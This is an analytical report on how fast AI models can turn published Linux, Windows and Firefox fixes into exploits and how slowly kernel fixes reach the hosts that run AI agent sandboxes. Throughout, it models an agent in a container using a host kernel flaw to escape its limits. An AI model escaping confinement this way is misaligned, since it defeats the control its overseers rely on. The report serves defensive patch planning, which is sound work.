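The blog's author works on a commercial database that competes with the website's sources, so he has an interest in finding fault with them. But the errors he describes are easy to check, and other averages disagree just as widely. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reported that the average time from public disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 over about five years. Its 44 days and Mandiant's −7 can both be correct because they measure different things.

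### The flaws that nobody exploits

Time-to-exploit figures cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the CVEs published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). That share will rise, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw more than a year after its publication.

Cisco Talos counted 48,196 CVEs in 2025. VulnCheck's list for that year has 336 flaws with evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days after it. Together these figures suggest that attackers exploit about 0.7% of published flaws by the end of the first month. An organisation with a 30-day patch deadline can therefore go for years without a break-in mainly because nobody tried to exploit its open flaws, even if a competent attacker could have built an exploit for many of them in a week.

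Mandiant's study found that 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or proof of concept had no known exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

The number of exploited flaws has also grown more slowly than the number of published ones. Garrity compared the flaws added to VulnCheck's list with all the CVEs published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%. Roughly 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, about the same as in earlier periods. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI on attacks has so far been "real but modest", but warns that evidence for recent flaws is still coming in.

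### How little of the data concerns sandboxes

The software that confines an agent makes up a small part of these records. In VulnCheck's 2025 list, network edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN equipment, had the most flaws with 191, followed by website content management systems with 163. Operating systems had 66 and virtualization software had 12, together about 9% of the list.

The number relevant to a Linux sandbox is probably smaller still. The 66 operating system flaws include those in Windows, Apple's systems and Android, and VulnCheck doesn't say how many were in the Linux kernel. Container software has no category of its own, so some container flaws may be among the 129 listed under open source software.

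Neither VulnCheck nor Rapid7 gives a count of container, hypervisor and kernel flaws in CISA's catalog, or a typical delay before CISA lists them. The flaw from the OpenAI incident, with its estimated 43 days, is a single case. Even a complete count might not support a reliable average, because with only a dozen virtualization flaws in a year, one that attackers first used three years after publication would add about three months to the mean.

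In VulnCheck's 2025 data, operating systems are the category exploited fastest. VulnCheck attributes this to companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announcing a flaw and its exploitation in the same notice. If so, the ranking partly reflects how these companies report attacks. It is weak evidence about how soon anyone would exploit a flaw in a host's Linux kernel that the kernel's developers had found and fixed themselves.

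### Too pessimistic for a sandbox host

Mandiant's average of −7 days exaggerates the danger that published flaws pose to a sandbox host. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the figure in a discussion of espionage groups that target VPNs and routers. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in internet-facing business servers. A company's internal Linux host is a less attractive target for espionage groups, and a zero-day in a firewall doesn't indicate how soon someone will exploit a kernel flaw that already has a fix.

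The N-days are the useful part of the data for patch deadlines. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, 44% of N-days were first seen being exploited more than a month after the patch. The sample includes only flaws that someone exploited.

The figures also record the first exploitation anywhere in the world. An outside attacker who uses a flaw against one company on the fifth day may reach another company months later or not at all. A host whose only likely attackers are outsiders therefore usually has more time to patch than the published time-to-exploit.

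### Too optimistic for a sandbox host

Some attacks never enter the data because nobody notices them. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), hypervisors often run operating systems that standard security tools cannot monitor, so intruders can work there without setting off an alert. In cases involving one backdoor, intruders remained undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of how and when an attacker got in may be gone by the time investigators arrive. Metrick and colleagues called their figures conservative because the first reported exploitation may not be the first that occurred.

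The organisations that report attacks are also unlikely to see one inside a private sandbox. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugin flaws, was the most frequent first reporter on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. CrowdSec and Shadowserver, which collect signs of attacks from across the internet, came next. If an agent used a kernel flaw on a company's internal server, the attack might send no traffic to any of them. It would enter the record only if the company noticed it and chose to report it.

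A more serious problem is that the data reflects which flaws attackers choose to exploit. An outside criminal can pick from tens of thousands of flaws and millions of machines, and has little reason to spend weeks on a kernel flaw that is useless without another way in. An agent in a container has far fewer options, so if it were trying to get past its limits, a flaw in the host's kernel could be the most useful one it has. The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an agent would try to use a given kernel flaw.

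Past delays also depended on how hard each exploit was to write. Mandiant's 2023 study compared a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin with one in Fortinet's VPN software. Attackers exploited the plugin flaw soon after an exploit appeared. They took much longer to exploit the Fortinet flaw, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because it was harder to use and the affected systems had more protections. Flaws in kernels and hypervisors often resemble the Fortinet one. jericho.blog notes that some of the most powerful exploits used to take a person weeks to write, and suggests that language models could change this. Laboratory tests already indicate that they do. If so, delays should shrink most for the kind of flaw that threatens a sandbox.

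Little of that change can appear in the 2025 figures. According to Kutscher, Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The Linux kernel was among the affected products. The low rate is some reassurance about outside attackers, but it depends on the same reporters and choice of targets as the rest of the list.

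## How quickly AI models turn a published fix into an exploit

Researchers can measure how fast an AI model could exploit a kernel flaw by giving it a public fix and timing how long it takes to produce a working exploit for the old version. Records of past attacks are a poor guide to this speed because most attackers never try to exploit kernel flaws. In 2026 several groups ran such experiments on browsers, Windows and the Linux kernel. Even the best models failed on many flaws. Successful attempts usually took hours, and their cost ranged from a few dollars for a crash to about $2,000 for full control of a machine.

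### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A fix spares an attacker from searching the Linux kernel's millions of lines of code for the error, and it often hints at what the error is. If the fix adds a check, the attacker can look for what goes wrong without it. Developers usually attach a note to each change, and some notes describe the problem or even how to reproduce it.

After finding the right lines, the attacker still has to trigger the error, which usually shows up as a crash, and then turn the crash into control despite protections meant to prevent that. Few people have the skills. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. According to Xiao and colleagues, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared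 about two weeks after the flaw became public in 2023. A 30-day patch deadline was tolerable partly because the few people who could do this work had no time to do it for every fix.

### Eighteen Firefox fixes

In their June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues tested six Anthropic models on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. They chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and Mozilla has moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. An attacker who can build an exploit before Firefox users get the fix can probably do the same for most other software.

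Each model worked in a Linux container with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. The researchers gave it the changed lines of code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the security advisory, the original bug report and Mozilla's test for the fix, any of which might have shown how to trigger the flaw.

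The first task was to make the old version crash. A crash counted only if the same input did not crash the fixed version, which ruled out unrelated errors. With three attempts per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. The first crash took about 12 minutes, 13 of the 14 came within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours.

The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should never be able to open, and that failed on the fixed version. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them within about 12 hours. If it had started when Mozilla published the fix that the first exploit was based on, it would have finished that exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the fix in Firefox 148. That is close to the 19-day median for the whole set.

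Each of these times is the sum of the model's fastest crash time and its fastest exploit time for that flaw, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. A defender should still plan around the fastest time, because an attacker with a budget can run many attempts at once and needs only one to work.

### Twenty-one Windows fixes without source code

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so anyone comparing two versions has to work from the finished program files, which lack the names and structure that make source code readable. To find out how much this slows a model down, Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. Each flaw let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The models therefore started out able to run programs on the machine, as an agent in a sandbox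 can, although a container usually restricts a program more than an ordinary user account does.

The models received the old and new files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's short public advisory. Mythos Preview triggered crashes using 18 of the 21 flaws, the first after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then gained full control of the machine through eight of the flaws, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per success.

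Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for a company's machines, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them. It forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any machine had received the patch. They regard Autopatch as one of the faster ways to manage patches, and a team that takes the full 30 days would be much further behind the attacker. For the most critical flaws, Microsoft can move faster by releasing fixes outside its monthly schedule or in a form that needs no restart.

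But deciding which flaws are emergencies has become harder. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and many teams use such ratings to decide what can wait. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14, compared with five of the seven that Microsoft considered more dangerous. A crash doesn't prove that a rating was wrong, because the ratings concern exploitation, but the model gained full control using at least one flaw that Microsoft had called unlikely to be exploited. The researchers suggest that the ratings reflect what is hard for human experts, which may differ from what is hard for a model.

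### Where the models differ

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.8's crash count was within three of Mythos Preview's on both systems, but it built only two exploits, compared with Mythos Preview's sixteen. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look similar. On Windows, Opus 4.8 completed several of the steps towards full control but failed to combine them.

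Mythos Preview was also more reliable. The researchers gave each model 50 attempts at each Firefox crash. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

Models improved quickly from one generation to the next. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, crashed two of the 18 and built no exploits. InfoQ (2026) reported that in an earlier Anthropic experiment on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits after hundreds of attempts and about $4,000 in usage fees. A few months later, Mythos Preview built eight exploits with only three attempts at each crash, though the costs are not directly comparable because the Firefox experiment used different flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a main reason Anthropic gave it to selected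 partners instead of releasing it generally.

### How far the Anthropic results carry

The success rates are rough because the tests covered only 18 and 21 flaws, so one more exploit in either test would have moved its rate by about five percentage points. The flaws were also not selected at random. The Windows test covered only one class of flaw, chosen because a program could automatically check whether an attempt had worked.

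The Firefox test left out the browser's other protections, so the eight engine exploits do not show that an attacker could take over a Firefox user's computer. The Windows results are more complete in this respect, since the models had to take full control of a live copy of Windows Server 2025.

Anthropic tested the public models with their safeguards switched off, and they might refuse the same work for an ordinary customer. Anthropic also benefits from impressive results, because they help it advertise its models and justify its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to look for similar findings from people outside the company.

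### Half of 841 flaws, for under $3 each

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises a study that predates Anthropic's. In that 2024 study, by Fang and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while GPT-3.5 and the open models of the time exploited none. All of those models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

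Ullah and colleagues worked on a much larger scale with CVE-Genie, a system that takes a CVE number and tries to reproduce the flaw in four stages. It first collects the description, the fix, any advisory and the source code of the vulnerable version. AI agents then get that version running, write an exploit for it, and write a separate program to check that the exploit has the expected effect. Other models review the work and reject shortcuts, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real software.

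A flaw counted as reproduced if the checking program confirmed the effect and the reviewing model accepted the check. The required effect depended on the flaw and could be, for example, a crash or the deletion of a record the attacker had no right to delete. This is a weaker standard than the full control in the Windows test.

CVE-Genie made up to three attempts to reproduce each of 841 flaws in open-source software, all published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. For 231 of those, no proof of concept was available to copy. Each attempt was limited to $5 and 45 minutes. Many of the failures came from reaching one of those limits, so an attacker with more money or time would probably have done somewhat better.

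CVE-Genie's 51% reproduction rate does not apply to a sandbox host, because most of the flaws it was tested on were in websites and software libraries. Memory errors, the usual kind of serious kernel flaw, made up only about 3% of the sample, and CVE-Genie did poorly on them. It reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries but only six of 34 in desktop applications.

Ullah and colleagues also measured how much the fix itself helps. They took 15 flaws that CVE-Genie could reproduce consistently and withheld part of the information. It reproduced ten without the fix and nine with only the short public description, though the latter took more time and money. Withholding the fix therefore makes reproducing a flaw harder but does not prevent it, at least for relatively easy flaws.

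In 2025, CVE-Genie had to split the work among several agents. A single agent with the same tools and all the information reproduced none of the 15 vulnerabilities. A year later, Xiao and colleagues needed little more than a command line and a text editor. Newer models seem able to do much of the work for which CVE-Genie's designers had to build a system around the model.

### The Linux kernel

The kernel matters most for a container, and the independent evidence on kernel flaws is fairly strong. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 kernel flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards people for demonstrating working exploits, so every flaw was known to be exploitable. The model received the fix, the kernel's source code and a virtual machine running the old kernel, but had no internet access.

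In a single run, it crashed the old kernel through 56 of the 100 flaws. Successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average, and none took longer than 34 minutes. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64, and further attempts added no more. The researchers checked the successful cases by hand and threw out four in which agents had used a debugging tool to fake a crash.

The model was probably not just remembering old exploits, because it succeeded on 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Pu and colleagues also compared their system with the best earlier automated method, which did not use a language model. That method had reproduced 42% of an older set of kernel flaws, taking almost 12 hours on average for each success. The new system reproduced 67% of the flaws in that set that the researchers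 could still rebuild, in 17 minutes on average.

The model had more trouble with kernel flaws that depended on two things happening at almost the same moment. It succeeded in seven of these 24 cases, compared with 49 of the other 76. Without the developers' notes, its overall success rate fell from 56% to 39%.

These were only crashes, and the Anthropic results suggest that models differ most in getting from a crash to control. *Aftershock* (2026), a November study of known Linux kernel flaws on Android phones, covers that step. Of 38 flaws that reached the exploit-building stage, AI agents turned 17 into working exploits that gave an ordinary app higher privileges. The median exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. Only ten of the 38 flaws had a published exploit of this kind before the experiment.

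The 38 had already passed an earlier stage, so the 45% success rate doesn't apply to kernel flaws in general. Android also differs from a Linux server in its settings and protections. The 14.3 hours exclude pauses between the agents' turns, so the actual time would be somewhat longer.

Even so, the 14.3-hour figure can stand in for A, the time the attacker needs. If a host gets its fix on the last day of a 30-day deadline and an exploit takes 14.3 hours, the host is exposed for more than 29 days. The exposure would be more than 13 days under the UK's 14-day limit, and more than two days under the three-day limit that CISA keeps for the worst flaws. Of the deadlines in the main rules, only FedRAMP's shortest, at 12 hours, would expire before the exploit was ready. A 30-day deadline might have been safe for the 21 flaws that the agents failed to exploit, but a server team can't reliably tell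 in advance whether agents will be able to exploit a new flaw.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview because it runs the model on its own systems. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. No company can then withdraw the model from outside attackers. Open-weight models are also attractive to companies as a basis for their own agents, because companies can host them privately. They are often cheap, too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

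*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports the most thorough test of an open-weight model on newly published fixes. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, against a limit of 48.

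This removes two of the doubts about Anthropic's Firefox test, since the researchers were independent and attacked the complete browser. It also took less operator skill than one might expect, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation and failed experiments.

The published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 there as well. Software with a good second barrier can evidently withstand this model's attacks, at least for now.

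Other November results point to lower costs. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system that runs several open-weight agents in parallel. On ExploitGym, whose 869 test cases include kernels and browser engines, the system built 157 exploits with GLM-5.3, compared with 129 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Total cost divided by the number of successes was about $116 per exploit for GLM-5.3 and $239 for GPT-5.5. Some of the advantage may come from the parallel system rather than the model. Success rates were modest, at 18% for GLM-5.3 and 15% for GPT-5.5.

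Anyday Security (2026), in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead*, gave GLM-5.3 the advisory and the fix for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. The model produced at least a crash for more than 200 of them, and the working exploits it built cost a median of $25.42. By Anyday's count, 80% of the flaws for which the model built a working exploit had no public exploit. Anyday was promoting its own service, which gives verified defenders the resulting exploits, so it has an interest in making the results look alarming. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, though, a server team should not delay a patch because no public exploit exists.

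### How long the lead lasts

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on hacking tasks mostly fall between four and seven months. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, and matched one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the gap for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months in October. The lag can be shorter on general abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

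That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. Since Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, anyone could probably download a model of similar ability to Mythos Preview within about seven months of Anthropic restricting it. Attacking simulated networks is a different task from turning a fix into an exploit, so the match may not be exact.

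Developers sometimes try to slow this down by restricting access to their models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks and planned to limit access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of October it was widely available. Ament and colleagues used it through several providers, including Z.ai, and met no refusals. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could just as easily claim the same.

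The lag between closed and open-weight models gives companies some warning. If a closed model can exploit a type of kernel flaw today, a company that runs its agents on open-weight models can expect the agents in its own sandboxes to be able to do the same within about half a year. If the company reviews its patch policy once a year, the policy could be out of date before the next review.

### Attackers have started

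Some of this has now happened in a real attack. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z, describe a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management product used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after the operator started with an empty workspace. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

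In time-to-exploit statistics, this attack would count as about four days, but most of that time passed before the operator began. An agent already running on a vulnerable host might start without that delay, so the hours of work are a better guide to its speed than the four days.

In November, Google reported finding a tool that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found it on an attacker's server. Whenever a widely used web application received a security fix, the tool analysed the changed code, wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. Web applications are easier targets than kernels, but Linux developers also publish the changed code with every kernel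 fix, and the *Aftershock* agents needed less than a day to turn such fixes into exploits.

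## How a fix reaches the machine that runs the sandbox

Several organisations handle a kernel fix between the day Linux developers publish it and the day a host runs it. The last is the host's supplier, and many patch deadlines start only when it releases a package. A server team can therefore meet all its deadlines and still run a vulnerable kernel for weeks after the fix is published.

### What there is to patch

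| Component | What it does for the sandbox | Who maintains it | How a fix reaches the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Keeps containers apart and controls the hardware | Linux kernel developers | The distribution's kernel package, then a restart |
| Container runtime, such as runc | Creates and starts containers | The Open Container Initiative, an open-source project | A package from the distribution, Docker or a cloud provider |
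| Hypervisor, such as KVM | Runs virtual machines | Kernel developers for KVM, other projects for the programs that imitate devices | The kernel package and separate packages |
| Device and network code | Connects the sandbox to disks and networks | Mostly kernel developers, with some separate libraries | Mostly the kernel package |
| GPU drivers | Give programs access to the chips that run AI models | AMD and kernel developers, or NVIDIA | The kernel package for AMD, a separate driver package for NVIDIA |

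Much of this software arrives in a single kernel package. The entries in UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* for May to July 2026 cover encryption code, several network protocols and KVM, and one kernel update can fix flaws in all of them. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051411* (2026) lists 305 flaws that Debian fixed in one kernel update on 14 May. One of them, in AMD's GPU driver, had a CVE number from 2023, so its fix may have been public for years.

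A team that tracks only its kernel version will miss updates to other components. Kubernetes, Docker and other platforms use runc, according to SecurityWeek, and both runc and NVIDIA's driver have their own updates. In February, Ubuntu (2026) warned users in a newsletter to prepare for the retirement of an old series of NVIDIA drivers. A host that still needs a retired driver could have the newest kernel but receive no more driver fixes.

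### The route of a kernel fix

First, someone reports a flaw and a developer writes a fix. Usually only a few people know about the flaw at this point, and an embargo may keep it that way, but sometimes the flaw is already public. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes six Linux flaws disclosed in October, one of which had a working exploit and no merged fix.

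The developers then merge the fix into mainline, the version of Linux in which all new work happens, and anyone can read it there. Mainline receives more than 200 changes on an average day, according to *Aftershock*, so a person could easily overlook one, but an attacker can have a program read them all. The CVE usually follows days or weeks later, so a company that waits for it starts later than an attacker who watches the source code.

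Most companies don't run the mainline kernel. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how maintainers copy fixes from mainline into stable and long-term support (LTS) versions, which get corrections but no new features. These versions usually have a new release every week or two. The maintainers first have to notice that a change matters to an older version, and if the code has changed a lot since that version, they also have to rework the fix.

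Next, the distribution's staff take fixes from an LTS version in batches, or pick urgent ones straight from mainline, and then build and test a kernel package. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, tests its kernels on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices, according to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026). During the PwnEscape incident in October, which involved a flaw in virtual machine isolation, the Linux distribution AlmaLinux put fixed kernels in a testing repository. It asked users to help check them before general release, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026).

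Release schedules add to the wait. Canonical used to update the Ubuntu kernel in three-week cycles, but urgent flaws, customer requests and faulty updates kept extending them, according to ITPro's *Ubuntu shifts to four-week update cycle*. It then moved to four-week cycles, with overlapping two-week cycles for critical and high-severity flaws. In September 2026 it switched to two-week cycles with a release every week, a change that Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes to the growing number of AI-driven CVEs. Teams that cannot wait for certification can use a faster, uncertified channel (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*).

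A distribution may also have many different kernels to fix. Canonical started a release cycle early because of Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user more privileges and that attackers have since exploited. The cycle began on 3 May (Canonical, *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026). Canonical was still releasing updates that covered the flaw on 21 May for Ubuntu's NVIDIA kernel (Cybersecurity Help, *SB2026052160*, 2026) and on 27 May for its Azure kernel (Cybersecurity Help, *SB2026052752*, 2026). In the meantime, it offered a workaround that switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel.

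Finally, the server team installs the package and restarts the host. The old kernel keeps running until the restart, so a tool that checks only installed packages can report the host as fixed while it is still vulnerable. Teams often save restarts for a maintenance window, even though the fix has been public since the merge.

### One kernel flaw, day by day

In late October, Ubuntu and Red Hat had not yet fixed CVE-2026-98432, a networking flaw that can give a remote attacker control of a server. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, according to *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix* (Sneddon, 2026).

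| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the public fix |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Linux developers publish the fix, and the CVE comes out | 0 |
| 30 October | Red Hat publishes a temporary measure that reduces the risk | 15 |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixed kernels for versions 8, 9 and 10 | 17 |
| 2 November | Canonical puts fixed kernels for three Ubuntu versions in an opt-in testing channel | 18 |
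| 3 November | Canonical is still working on Ubuntu's kernels for cloud providers | 19 |
| 10 November | Ubuntu lists 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04 as fixed, but 20.04, 18.04 and 16.04 as vulnerable | 26 |

Atlas' *Linux's October 2026 TCP Use-After-Free* (2026) gives the date of the fix, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-98432* gives the CVE date and final status. The Hacker News reported the steps in between, which follow Red Hat's and Canonical's notices.

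Suppose three companies have the same policy of installing a fix within 30 days of the package's release. The one using Red Hat has until 1 December, 47 days after the fix became public. The one using Ubuntu 24.04 has until 10 December, or 56 days, if the regular package came out on 10 November. For the one using Ubuntu 20.04, the 30 days had not started by 10 November.

The reasons for the delay seem to differ between distributions. Red Hat first rated the flaw as moderate and later raised it to critical, which may have delayed its fix. Sneddon reports that Debian released its fix weeks before Ubuntu, and suggests that the set testing period in Canonical's new schedule held Ubuntu's back. A server team on Debian could therefore have taken a couple of weeks to install the fix and still have finished before a team on Ubuntu could start.

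Fixes for runc arrived much faster in 2025. According to *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), the maintainers told suppliers about three flaws on 16 October and published them on 5 November. Ubuntu's notice for its fixed packages, *USN-7851-1* (2025), is dated 4 November, and AlmaLinux's packages followed on 7 November, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Red Hat and Amazon Web Services also issued advisories. The suppliers had 20 days to prepare in private, so they had only two or three days of work left once the flaws were public. runc is also much smaller than the kernel, and its updates are easier to test.

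Cloud providers that maintain their own version of Linux must go through the same steps. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-53365* (2026) dates one flaw, in kernel code that virtual machines use to communicate with their host, to 13 July. AWS's *ALAS2023-2026-2057* (2026) lists the fix in a 17 August update to Amazon's Linux distribution. If this was the first Amazon package with the fix, customers waited 35 days before they could install it, which is longer than a 30-day deadline.

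### Fixes that nobody labels

Kernel developers often correct an error without knowing that an attacker could use it, so the change looks like hundreds of others that week. Developers can add a tag to identify the change that introduced the error, or to ask the maintainers of stable versions to take the fix. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of the changes in long-term support (LTS) versions had neither tag. A neural network called AUTOSEL picks out likely fixes from the untagged changes, and maintainers check its suggestions by hand.

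This process misses some fixes for months. About 30% of the patches reached the LTS versions out of order, after patches that developers had written later. Half of these took more than 100 days to arrive, while all the patches ported in order took less than 80. Depending on the LTS version, 73% to 81% of the patches ported in order had a tag, compared with 26% to 40% of the late ones. The missing tags are probably not the only cause, because the late patches were also more often large, and large patches are harder to adapt to an older kernel.

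If nobody recognises a fix as a security fix, it gets no CVE. Vulnerability scanners that work from CVE lists then won't report that it is missing, and no remediation deadline starts. An attacker who has a model read every change may still work out what it fixes. A company that promptly installs all kernel updates will get the fix anyway, but one that installs only updates marked as security fixes may not.

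A CVE doesn't guarantee attention either, because most server teams don't have time to assess even one day's new kernel CVEs. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, sorted 481 kernel CVEs published by 24 July, about 20 a day. They included the flaw from the OpenAI incident. Sultan concluded that in general none of them called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular kinds of system.

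Android has a similar problem. Of the 17 flaws that the *Aftershock* agents exploited, only three had appeared in Android's security bulletins by September. A phone maker that used the bulletins to decide what was urgent would have missed the other 14.

### Fixes that have not reached the distribution

CVE-2026-80521 is a Linux kernel memory error that affects container isolation. The security company DepthFirst reported it on 5 August 2026, and developers published a fix the next day. On 23 September, 48 days after the fix, Ubuntu had still not released a package for any affected version, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). DepthFirst had published a working exploit on 22 September. There were no confirmed reports of attacks.

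Whittaker (2026) reports in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that Ubuntu had given the flaw medium priority, even though its severity score was 7.8 out of 10. The medium priority may explain much of the wait, because Canonical's two-week cycles were for critical and high-severity flaws. A regular four-week cycle began on 3 August, three days before the fix (Canonical, 2026). If the fix missed that cycle, the next one would have ended around 28 September.

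PCI DSS and the UK's Cyber Essentials both count from the release of an update, so neither deadline had started on day 48. Under a policy that counts from the CVE, the deadline would have been running, but the server team would have had no Ubuntu package to install and would probably have recorded an exception rather than a missed deadline. The team could also have built its own kernel with the public fix, but without Canonical's testing. That may sometimes be worth doing for a host that runs agents.

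A device can receive regular updates and still lack a fix. For another flaw, a corrected version of Google's Android kernel was available on 1 July 2026, but *Aftershock* reports that the Pixel 10 still lacked the fix on 15 September, 76 days later. The phone had received three firmware releases and two kernel updates in that time, but the updates came from an older branch of the kernel without the fix. The flaw from the OpenAI incident was also still unfixed on the study's Pixel phones on 15 September, 73 days after the flaw was published.

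### How long the delays usually are

Li and colleagues made the broadest measurement, covering 21 kernel versions from eight distributions. They counted the days each patch took to get from mainline into a distribution's kernel. About 5% of patches took more than 100 days in the three newest LTS versions, compared with 15% to 25% in older ones.

Distributions generally take longer because most of their patches pass through an LTS version first. About 20% of patches took 100 days or more to reach Amazon's and Android's kernels, which were among the faster ones. At SUSE, another supplier of Linux for businesses, about 20% took more than 300 days. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without taking in a batch of LTS fixes. Its maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other work.

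These figures cover all patches, and distributions may handle known security fixes faster. The study leaves out Red Hat, mainly for lack of public data, and dates from 2024, before Canonical sped up its schedule. It is better evidence that some fixes take months than of how long a serious fix takes today.

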